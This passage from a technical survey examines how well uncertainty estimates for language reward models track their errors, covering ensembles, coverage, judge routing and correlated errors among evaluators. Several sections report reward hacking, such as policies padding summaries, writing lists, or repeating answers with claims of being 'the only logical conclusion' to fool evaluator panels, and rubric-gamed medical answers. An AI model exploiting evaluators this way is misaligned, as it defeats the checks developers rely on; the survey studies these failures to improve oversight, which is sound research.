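None of these scores is a low quantile or CVaR of the posterior. Joint divergence comes closest because it penalises a method that gives too little probability to many errors occurring together, but it still averages over all outcomes.

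Coverage, a more direct measure, is the share of true values that fall inside a method's stated intervals. A 95% interval should contain the truth 95% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) measured coverage for networks that predict the results of simulated car-bumper crashes. A ten-member ensemble made better predictions than dropout with a learned drop rate, but its coverage was less than half of what it should have been. Dropout reached full coverage with a tenth of the training compute, though its intervals were somewhat too wide.

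This was one engineering benchmark with no deliberate distribution shift, and coverage combines errors on both sides of the interval. The lower side matters for a cautious agent, and a test of it would count how often the true reward falls below the estimated 5% quantile. This can be done for language models by using a gold reward model as the true reward.

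## How well uncertainty estimates track the errors of language reward models

Studies of language reward models have mostly checked whether the uncertainty estimate is larger where the reward model is wrong. This is an easier test than counting how often the true reward falls below a predicted low quantile. An estimate must pass it to be much use for any kind of cautious decision, but an estimate that passes may still have the wrong scale or tail.

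### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, hoped to reduce the need for human comparisons through active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. They built each ensemble member by copying one pretrained language model, adding a final layer with random weights and fine-tuning the whole network. To make the members differ more, they also gave each comparison a random weight of 0 or 2 in each member's training data.

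The algorithm chose from about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step it drew 16 comparisons at random and kept one, until it had 4,096. Gleave and Irving tried three rules for which comparison to keep: the one whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, the one on which the members' probabilities varied most, and the one containing the summary that a randomly picked member scored highest. With a model of 417 million parameters and five random seeds, none of the rules did significantly better than choosing at random.

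Poor uncertainty estimates are only one possible reason for this. The comparisons might all have been about equally informative, in which case no rule for choosing among them could have beaten random selection. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as an artificial rater whose probability of preferring each summary they knew exactly. They then trained ensembles on a sample of its choices. For each pair of summaries, they measured the ensemble's error by the KL divergence between its prediction and the rater's true probability, and estimated epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the members' predictions.

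The rank correlation between the uncertainty estimates and the errors was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, the best result in the study. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. The correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in rank. Randomly weighting the data made no significant difference.

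The same ensembles gave well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Calibration is an average, so a well-calibrated model can still be far off on individual pairs. If a model predicts 60% for two equally large groups of pairs whose true probabilities are 90% and 30%, it is perfectly calibrated over the two groups together but wrong by 30 points on every pair.

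Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They conjecture that staying close to that model makes fine-tuning work with few labels but also removes the disagreement that an ensemble needs. Their experiments did not vary the pretrained model, so they could not confirm this.

They also suggest, extrapolating from the rise between 3 and 42 members, that thousands of members might be enough. That seems optimistic, because for normally distributed scores the relative error of an estimated variance falls from about 100% with 3 members to 22% with 42, so 42 members already remove most of the noise that comes from having few.

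A correlation of 0.36 is also hard to interpret, because uncertainty describes the likely size of an error, not its actual size. Suppose the estimates are perfect, so that each error is drawn from a normal distribution with exactly the estimated standard deviation. If the estimates are lognormally distributed and about two thirds of them lie within a factor of 1.5 of the median, the rank correlation between estimate and error size is only about 0.4. With a factor of 2, it is about 0.6. So the ensembles may have been poor, or the pairs may have differed little in how uncertain they really were. The second possibility would also explain why active learning failed.

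### Four methods on the same benchmark

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty under one procedure:

- 20 small heads on a frozen backbone
- 8 LoRA adapters
- 20 dropout masks on the final embedding of a fine-tuned language model
- a linear head with a Laplace approximation

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested it on RewardBench. They started from either general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models. The adapters and dropout needed more computing power, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

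Every method gives each response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction about a pair of responses counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap. The confident-false rate is the share of all pairs for which the prediction is confident but wrong, which is the most worrying outcome. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs for which the prediction is confident and correct.

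To rank the methods, the researchers combine these rates with the accuracy a:

score = CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a),

where CT is the confident-true rate and CF the confident-false rate. The constant 0.2 is a compromise between rewarding accuracy and rewarding well-placed confidence. An invented example with two models that are each right on 80 of 100 pairs shows what the compromise permits:

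| | Confident and right | Unsure and right | Confident and wrong | Unsure and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 35 | 45 | 2 | 18 | 0.36 |
| Model D | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 |

Model D reports high confidence in all its judgments, including the wrong ones, and still gets the higher score. Its confidence therefore gives a developer no warning of mistakes. For a cautious agent, the confident-false rate is more relevant than the overall ranking.

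The linear head scored highest in most settings, but the small heads beat it on the 62,000-pair dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods with a frozen backbone gained a lot from starting with a Skywork model but did worse than adapters and dropout when starting from a general-purpose one. This makes sense, since a frozen backbone can't learn features it lacks. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, so *RewardUQ* suggests that much of it would have benefited from a different starting model.

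Scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attributed to greater overconfidence in larger models. Their more detailed results complicate this explanation, because the confident-false rate fell with size, though more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. Both can be true if overconfidence means the share of mistakes that are confident. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 85% while the confident-false rate falls from 6% to 5%, confident mistakes become rarer overall but grow from a fifth of all mistakes to a third. A larger model would then make fewer errors, but its uncertainty estimate would catch a smaller share of them.

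Calibration plots for two of the general-purpose models show a different pattern. The 0.6-billion-parameter model mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, but it was slightly overconfident when its predictions were further from 50%. So the claim that larger models are more overconfident may plausibly explain the ranking scores, but it does not hold for calibration in general.

### What the intervals test

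*RewardUQ* also checks whether the reward intervals are calibrated. Placing the first response at the top of its interval and the second at the bottom gives an upper bound on the probability that a rater prefers the first. Doing the reverse gives a lower bound. The researchers group pairs with similar bounds and record an error when the share of pairs in which the first response won falls below the group's average lower bound or above its average upper bound. According to the *RewardUQ* project page, this error stayed below 0.04 for all methods, and the calibration error of the predicted probabilities stayed below 0.10. However, the small heads' bound error rose sharply on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting.

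These low errors are weaker evidence than they appear. The test penalises only bounds that are too tight, so bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would give an error of zero. It also averages within groups, which can hide wrong bounds. If two pairs have a lower bound of 60% and true probabilities of 90% and 40%, the average of 65% is above the bound, so the test records no error even though the bound is wrong for the second pair.

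The width of the intervals also depends on β, which is 2 for the small heads and dropout but 0.5 for the linear head. If u is the correct standard deviation and is the same for both responses, and their errors are normal and independent, then when two intervals barely separate, the probability that the order is wrong is 0.2% with β = 2 and 24% with β = 0.5. "Confident" is therefore a much stronger claim for the small heads and dropout than for the linear head, and differences in their confident-false rates partly reflect the settings of β.

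None of this tests a 5% or 1% tail. The intervals are symmetric, whereas a response that lost all its comparisons has a longer tail on the low side, as in the five-rater example. A rater's choice also contains very little information about how bad a response is. Raters reject a response 95% of the time if it is truly 3 points worse than its rival, and 99.8% of the time if it is 6 points worse. CVaR would differ greatly between these two cases, but telling them apart would take many labels for the same pair, and a benchmark normally has one.

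The number of pairs also limits the test. RewardBench has about 3,000, so a correct 1% bound should fail on about 30. A cautious agent most needs the bound to hold on the most uncertain tenth of pairs, but a correct bound should fail on only about 3 of those, too few to distinguish it from one that fails twice as often. The researchers did not test responses produced by optimisation because they wanted to assess the quality of the estimates separately from the details of policy training.

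### Distance from the training data

An uncertainty estimate can also directly measure how far a pair of responses is from the training data. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with an 8-billion-parameter model that reads two responses together and predicts the gap between their rewards. Predicting only the gap avoids the problem of the free constant.

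The model works in four steps:

1. Limit how much certain layers can stretch their inputs (spectral normalisation), so that distances between the network's internal representations remain meaningful.
2. Pass the final representation through a fixed set of random cosine functions, which gives a list of features φ. A weighted sum of these features, g, is the predicted gap. This layer approximates a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.
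3. After training, compute the covariance Σ of the weights with the same kind of formula as last-layer Laplace.
4. Set u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), where λ is a scaling factor, and divide the predicted gap by u.

A predicted gap of 2 points gives a probability of 88% when u is 1 and 81% when u is 1.4. Because cosines are bounded, u levels off, so it can't distinguish between a pair that is far from the training data and one that is extremely far.

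Xu and colleagues trained the model on 6,766 pairs from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. It was about as accurate as an ordinary model trained on the same pairs. They found that its average uncertainty was higher on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on training and held-out pairs from that dataset. RM-Bench is a harder test in which the style of a response is often a misleading clue to its quality.

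Within each benchmark, predictions were wrong more often on pairs with higher uncertainty. On their conference poster, Xu and colleagues report correlations between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. These correlations are modest, but they could not have reached −1 because each prediction is either right or wrong. About 13% of predictions were wrong on RewardBench, so even an estimate that ranked every error as more uncertain than every correct answer would have a rank correlation of −0.58. On RM-Bench, where about a third of predictions were wrong, the limit is about −0.81.

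To test whether uncertainty estimates are useful in practice for deciding when to consult a much larger language model, Xu and colleagues sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving a verdict. They compared this with sending the same number of pairs chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
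|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the judge a quarter of the pairs, chosen by uncertainty, achieved about two thirds of the improvement from sending all of them. Choosing the same number at random achieved less than a fifth. The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder, but routing by uncertainty was still better when both methods had the same amount of time. In about 540 seconds, it reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for random routing, which made nearly twice as many calls to the judge.

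The gains were uneven. With 42.5% of all RewardBench pairs sent to the judge, routing by uncertainty reached 90.0% accuracy on the safety questions, below the 91.6% for random routing. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the reward model alone was right on 44.9% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, so its errors there were systematic. Sending 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the hardest ones to 65.3%, compared with 78.9% for the judge alone. About 40% of the possible improvement was still missing because many of the pairs that the reward model got wrong were not among its most uncertain.

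Random routing is also a weak baseline. A stronger one would send the judge the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps, which can be found without a posterior. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from knowing that a pair is close, and the distance from the training data would add nothing. Gleave and Irving included a similar rule in their experiment for the same reason.

### Responses that someone has optimised

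Benchmark pairs are only mildly unfamiliar. They come from a different source than the training data, but nobody selected them for their high reward model scores. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary responses with responses found by search. They trained two reward models on labels from a gold reward model, changing only the random seed, and compared the disagreement between the two models with the gold score.

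For ordinary responses, Bukharin and colleagues found almost no relationship between gold scores and the disagreement between two reward models. They then trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scored above average and the other scored very low. For these responses, greater disagreement went with much lower gold scores. The first model's average score was similar in both sets, so the low gold scores reflect errors by that model rather than bad answers it had correctly scored low. They conclude that high disagreement is a useful warning, but that penalising small differences in disagreement may just add noise to training.

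The second result comes from the most favourable case, since the policy was optimized for disagreement between the two models. An ordinary policy is optimized for high reward and may find responses that one or both models overrate. Disagreement would reveal such a response only if one model overrates it and the other does not.

### Deferring, labelling and penalising

Deferring hard cases to a better judge has the best support in these measurements, because it requires the least of the estimate, which only has to put the pairs in the right order. If every u were ten times too small, a developer could lower the threshold and send the same pairs. Mistakes also do little harm, since a needless referral uses one call to the judge and a missed one leaves the reward model's answer unchanged.

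Choosing which examples to label also depends only on how the uncertainty estimates rank them, but the evidence that this helps is more mixed. Gleave and Irving found no benefit for summaries, while an earlier ensemble method they cite reduced the labels needed in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games tested. Samplawski and colleagues' ensembles also chose useful examples for matching plots to equations. An uncertain pair is worth labelling only if its label would improve predictions on other pairs, which varies from task to task. Developers can check this by labelling a random sample of the same size and comparing the results.

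A pessimistic reward, μ − kσ, depends on the scale of the uncertainty estimate as well as its ranking. If u is half as large as it should be, the penalty is half as large too, and neither a rank correlation nor a routing experiment would reveal the problem. Retuning k can correct u if it is too small by the same factor everywhere, but not if the error grows as responses become less familiar. Xu and colleagues' estimate applies to a pair of responses and its scale depends on λ, so an agent couldn't subtract it from one response's reward as a standard deviation. CVaR depends on the shape of the tail as well as its scale.

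A gold reward model would make a direct test practical. Researchers could put the gold and learned rewards on the same scale, draw best-of-n responses at increasing n, and count how often the gold reward falls below the estimated 5% quantile. If the quantile were correct, about 50 of 1,000 responses at each n would fall below it, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a true rate of 10% would be easy to detect. If the count rose with n, the estimate would be failing on the responses that optimisation selects.

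## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

An ensemble can rank ordinary errors well and still fail on the responses that optimisation selects. Its members learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same pretrained network, so they may all overrate the same response. Their scores then agree, so a cautious objective does not lower the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023, and Afrin and Shihab worked out the algebra behind it in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026).

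### What disagreement leaves out

Afrin and Shihab write the score that ensemble member j gives a response as

r_j = q + b_j + e_j.

Member j's score for a response is q + b_j + e_j, where q is the response's true quality, b_j is the member's arbitrary constant for the prompt, and e_j is its error on this response. The shared error ē is the average of e_j over the J members. Each e_j equals ē plus a deviation d_j, and the deviations sum to zero. Averaging the scores therefore cancels the deviations but leaves ē in full. Disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores after centring removes the constants, is the average of d_j², which does not depend on ē.

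In this invented example, five members score two responses:

| | True quality | Members' scores | Shared error | Disagreement (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Response B | 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 2 |

Response B is better than response A, and the ensemble's average score for B is exactly right. But the mean, the minimum, CVaR and every spread penalty rank A above B.

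No statistic of the scores can reveal the shared error. If A's true quality were 3 instead of 1, all five members would still score it 3, and they would be right. More generally, let h be any function that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error changes the shared error by h but leaves every score, and anything computed from the scores, the same. The scores are therefore compatible with any shared error. Identifying the actual error requires either outside information about quality or an assumption that restricts h.

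This result is about the members' scores, and the exact posterior may capture uncertainty that those scores miss. If the comparisons leave open whether a feature is good, the exact posterior includes reward functions that score it differently, so an ensemble whose members all score the feature highly has an approximation error. If raters themselves prefer persuasive wrong answers, the exact posterior also concentrates on the wrong score, which is a model error.

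### Effective size and the cost of searching

Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the shared error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J),

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with error variance σ² = 1. If the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.6, the error variance of the ensemble mean increases from 0.2 to 0.68, while the expected mean squared deviation of members from that mean falls from 0.8 to 0.32. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore shrink as the ensemble became less reliable.

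The first formula also gives the number of independent members whose average would be equally accurate:

effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Five members whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent members. Adding more members at that correlation never raises the effective size above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Afrin and Shihab also limit how much selection can add to the remaining error. Suppose an agent chooses the best of K responses by average score. If v is the variance of the shared error and its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected error of the chosen response is at most √(2v log K). The proof has three steps:

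1. For any λ > 0, exp(λ × the largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ × error) over all K responses.
2. By the assumption about the tails, each term in the sum averages at most exp(λ²v/2). The expected largest error is therefore at most (log K)/λ + λv/2.
3. Setting λ = √(2 log K / v) makes this as small as possible and gives √(2v log K).

The agent may also miss a better response among the K. The expected loss in true quality is at most twice the same bound. The table gives the bound for K = 64 and σ² = 1, and the expected error if all variables are normally distributed and independent across responses and true quality also has variance 1.

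| Ensemble | Effective size | Bound on the chosen response's error | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Five independent members | 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The bound is loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 settings, the average error of the chosen response never exceeded 56% of the bound. Correlation affects the expected error even more than the bound, since five correlated members leave almost three times as much inflation as five independent ones.

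Effective size describes the variance of an average and does not determine how often all members fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives an example with three models that are each wrong half the time, where any two are both wrong a quarter of the time. The errors in each pair are independent, so the effective size is 3. But with these same pairwise figures, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time or never. A rule that accepts a response only if every member approves would do badly in the first case and well in the second.

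### An audit on school mathematics

Afrin and Shihab also tested five real, public reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They used them to choose among 32 answers to each problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote the answers, only 3% of which were correct. Because a program can check the final number, they knew the true quality of every answer.

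They compared six ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, the single model that did best on separate problems, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, an average weighted to minimise the variance of the error, and *CARE* (2026), which models the scores as a mixture of true quality and hidden factors that mislead several judges at once.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen | 95% interval |
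|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% | 3.3–12.5% |
| *CARE* | 9.2% | 4.2–14.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Minimum | 10.8% | 5.8–16.7% |
| Mean minus standard deviations | 10.8% | 5.8–16.7% |
| Variance-minimising weights | 10.8% | 5.8–16.7% |

No rule reliably beat the plain mean. Of the 120 test problems, the three rules at the bottom of the table each solved 13 and the mean solved 12. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every rule failed to choose a correct answer for most of the problems that had one. The test was too small to detect an advantage of two or three percentage points, and the results might be different with a stronger generator.

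Averaged over all choices of members, the five-member ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overestimated the quality of the answers it picked by less.

In an earlier audit, Afrin and Shihab measured errors against a separate reward model instead of an exact check. An ensemble of four members from three families had an effective size of about 1.5. Going from one member to four reduced the overstatement at K = 32 by 33% for one generator and 46% for another, but reduced the loss in quality relative to the best available response by only 10% and 16%, respectively.

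In a small pilot, they also trained a language model on the prompts that caused the most disagreement. A held-out judge scored it 0.023 higher than a model trained on random prompts, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. Three training runs were too few to show whether choosing training data by disagreement helps.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size to compare five-member ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds (pretraining ensembles) with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds (fine-tuning ensembles). The models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters, and the tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news accurately.

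Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run share errors that can't be detected by comparing their scores. In a best-of-64 test on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, the average score of the chosen summaries rose from 0.67 to 2.88 according to the model that chose them. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the same summaries at 2.63, and models with other pretraining seeds at 2.35. An ensemble whose members share a pretraining seed would therefore detect less than half of the inflation that an ensemble with different pretraining seeds would. Neither ensemble would detect errors common to all 25 models.

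Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with a larger reward model, T5-XXL, by counting how often it scored the selected response higher than an ordinary one from the same policy. The table gives these win rates for the 3-billion-parameter reward models, with 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for the assistant.

| Rule for combining scores | Summaries, pretraining ensemble | Summaries, fine-tuning ensemble | Assistant, pretraining ensemble | Assistant, fine-tuning ensemble |
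|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

A single reward model averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on the assistant task. On summaries, whether the ensemble members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. On the assistant task, the rule mattered at least as much, and a fine-tuning ensemble with the mean beat a pretraining ensemble with any other rule. Cautious rules were slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models on summaries. At 220 million parameters, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the pretraining ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

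Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did, and the ensembles no longer prevented overoptimisation. Using the smallest reward models on summarisation, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.01. The T5-XXL score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 for a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 for the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for a pretraining ensemble. The pretraining ensemble's greater diversity cut the drop by more than half compared with the single model, but the extra optimisation still made the summaries worse. With larger reward models, the pretraining ensembles' T5-XXL score did not fall in this way.

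The T5-XXL judge was trained on the same feedback as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on this feedback, to compare responses. Ensembles still did better than single models in these comparisons, but there was more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policy drifted.

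They then looked for habits that the trained policies had acquired and found five that the ensembles did not prevent:

- The assistant wrote lists. About 8% of the responses in the feedback data had this format, but the share rose to about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its members used alone.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled.
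- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers.

Raters chose responses with lists about as often as they rejected them, so the comparisons contained no simple preference for lists, but the reward models still learned something that raised their scores. Raters did, however, slightly prefer summaries that were longer and copied more, and optimisation exaggerated that preference far beyond anything in the data. On news summaries, every reward model favoured short, vague text, which is unlikely to contain errors. Ensembles therefore helped little on that task, and varying the pretraining seeds made little difference.

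### Correlated errors among language-model judges

Recent measurements suggest that a panel of language-model judges from several companies is much less diverse than it looks, although it might seem more diverse than an ensemble trained on one dataset.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture.

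Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the average correlation between errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% predicted for independent judges of the same quality. Smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges, even when given the correct answers. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel.

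Newer models have not solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses on part of RewardBench 2:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective size | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
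| Five open and six frontier models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Some of the 0.56 correlation may come from wrong labels in the benchmark, because good judges will all be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently errs on 4% of pairs. The judges would then appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that label noise had a small effect, but they tested this on the open models, which make so many real errors that a few wrong labels hardly matter.

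Their comparison of training seeds is closer to the ensembles used in RLHF. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second of these judges to the panel raised its effective size by only 0.11.

### Training against several evaluators

These panels judged responses that nobody had optimised to score well with them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a policy against such a panel. A 4-billion-parameter model answered GSM8K problems, and its reward was the log-probability that an evaluator assigned to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Early in training, this worked almost as well as checking the answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When they continued training, the reward kept increasing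 but accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to repeat its answer and state that it was the only logical conclusion.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators built on Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy found templates that most of the evaluators accepted. Averaging log-probabilities is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators assign 99% and the fourth assigns 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned 31%. A single evaluator could therefore have blocked a bad answer, but only by giving it a very low probability.

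Evaluators can also share an error because they share instructions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria a good answer should meet. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared its answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

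About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Adding a fourth judge with the same rubric would not have helped, because the mistake was in the rubric. The judges without rubrics are also an imperfect standard, but the reversal is too large to ignore.

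During training, a weak grader wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as a strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For instance, both accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion.

### More diverse members

The most direct remedy is to build ensembles whose members have less in common. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) draws this conclusion after deriving the same limit on effective size for a combination of reward models. Results from pretraining seeds support it, but pretraining each member separately takes a lot of compute. An ensemble from five pretraining runs raised the win rate on summaries by 2.7 percentage points over one from five fine-tuning runs, and the policy still learned the habits that all members rewarded.

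Mixing strong and weak models takes less computation. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of frontier and open models had an average correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel of 11 was less accurate on RewardBench 2 than the three frontier judges alone, because the errors the weaker judges added outweighed the benefit of their independence. On a safety dataset where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel scored higher, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

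Another option is to assume enough about the shared error to estimate it. *CARE* assumes a particular structure of hidden factors and also requires deciding which factor represents quality. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend exploring distance-aware reward models, which assume that uncertainty grows as responses become less like the training data. Such a model could flag a policy that answers everything with lists, even if every ensemble member gives lists high scores. These assumptions may be reasonable, but the scores cannot confirm them.

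### Outside anchors

An anchor is a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as an exact check or fresh human labels. Rentschler and Roberts found that a few anchors were enough to stabilise training in their setting. They repeated the long training run with a single evaluator, but included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. It is unclear how well this would work for tasks without exact answers.

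If an anchor's error is independent of the ensemble's and has variance τ², measuring every member against the anchor adds τ² to the apparent variance of the shared error and leaves disagreement among members unchanged. Noise in the anchor therefore looks the same as an error that all members share. This noise may have inflated the correlations in Afrin and Shihab's earlier audit, so the true effective size of those four members could be above 1.5.

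Two anchors with independent errors avoid this. If the ensemble's error is measured once against each anchor, the covariance of the two measurements estimates the variance of the ensemble's own error, because the anchors' errors cancel on average. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625 and each anchor's error had variance 1, the estimate was 1.63 with one anchor and 0.62 with two.

Independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two anchors whose rankings differ this much can't both be close to the truth, and similar rankings might come from a shared error.

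Afrin and Shihab turn the two-anchor idea into a certificate, a guaranteed limit on the error of the chosen response:

1. Draw two responses to each of m prompts, and score them with the ensemble and both anchors.
2. For each anchor, calculate the ensemble's apparent error on both responses and subtract one from the other. This removes the prompt's constant.
3. Multiply the two anchors' differences, average over the prompts and halve the result. This estimates the variance of the ensemble's error.
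4. Add a margin for sampling error, and convert the total into a limit for the best of K responses.

Afrin and Shihab tested the method on GSM8K with 80 pairs of responses, using the exact check as one anchor and a reward model as the other. The typical variance estimate was 0.017, but the margin was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and K, the limit was no better than the largest error the scoring scale allowed. They calculate that reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, more than the 62,000 comparisons in the smallest training set in *RewardUQ*.

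Under their formula, even 100,000 pairs would not give a useful limit here. Because the formula assumes only that errors never exceed 2, its last step adds (2/3) · log(K/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For K = 32 responses and δ = 2.5%, this term is 4.8, which already exceeds the maximum error. Even a tighter version of the formula gives no limit below 2 unless the variance is below about 0.001. If developers assumed that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, 100,000 pairs would give a limit of about 0.7.

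Measuring the average inflation directly takes much less work. Developers can draw K responses to each prompt, have people rate only the one the ensemble selects, and compare the ratings with the ensemble's scores. If the ratings and scores share a 0-to-1 scale, 400 rated prompts give the average inflation with a standard error of at most 0.05. Developers could detect a widespread habit such as padding from this average, but they could miss a rare and serious error. The average also holds only for that policy and that K, so developers need new ratings as training changes the policy.

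## Whether tail-focused objectives amplify approximation errors

An error that every ensemble member shares appears in no statistic of their scores, whichever risk measure an agent uses. Other errors distort the shape of the posterior, and for those the choice of risk measure may matter a great deal. The case against tail objectives such as CVaR rests on three premises:

1. Approximate posteriors err more in the bad tail than at the centre.
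2. A tail objective magnifies the error.
3. An agent that searches for the response with the best tail value finds responses whose tail value is overstated.

All three hold under some conditions. Even together, they do not show that an agent with a poor posterior should maximise the mean instead, because maximising the mean also exploits errors.

### Errors in the tail and at the centre

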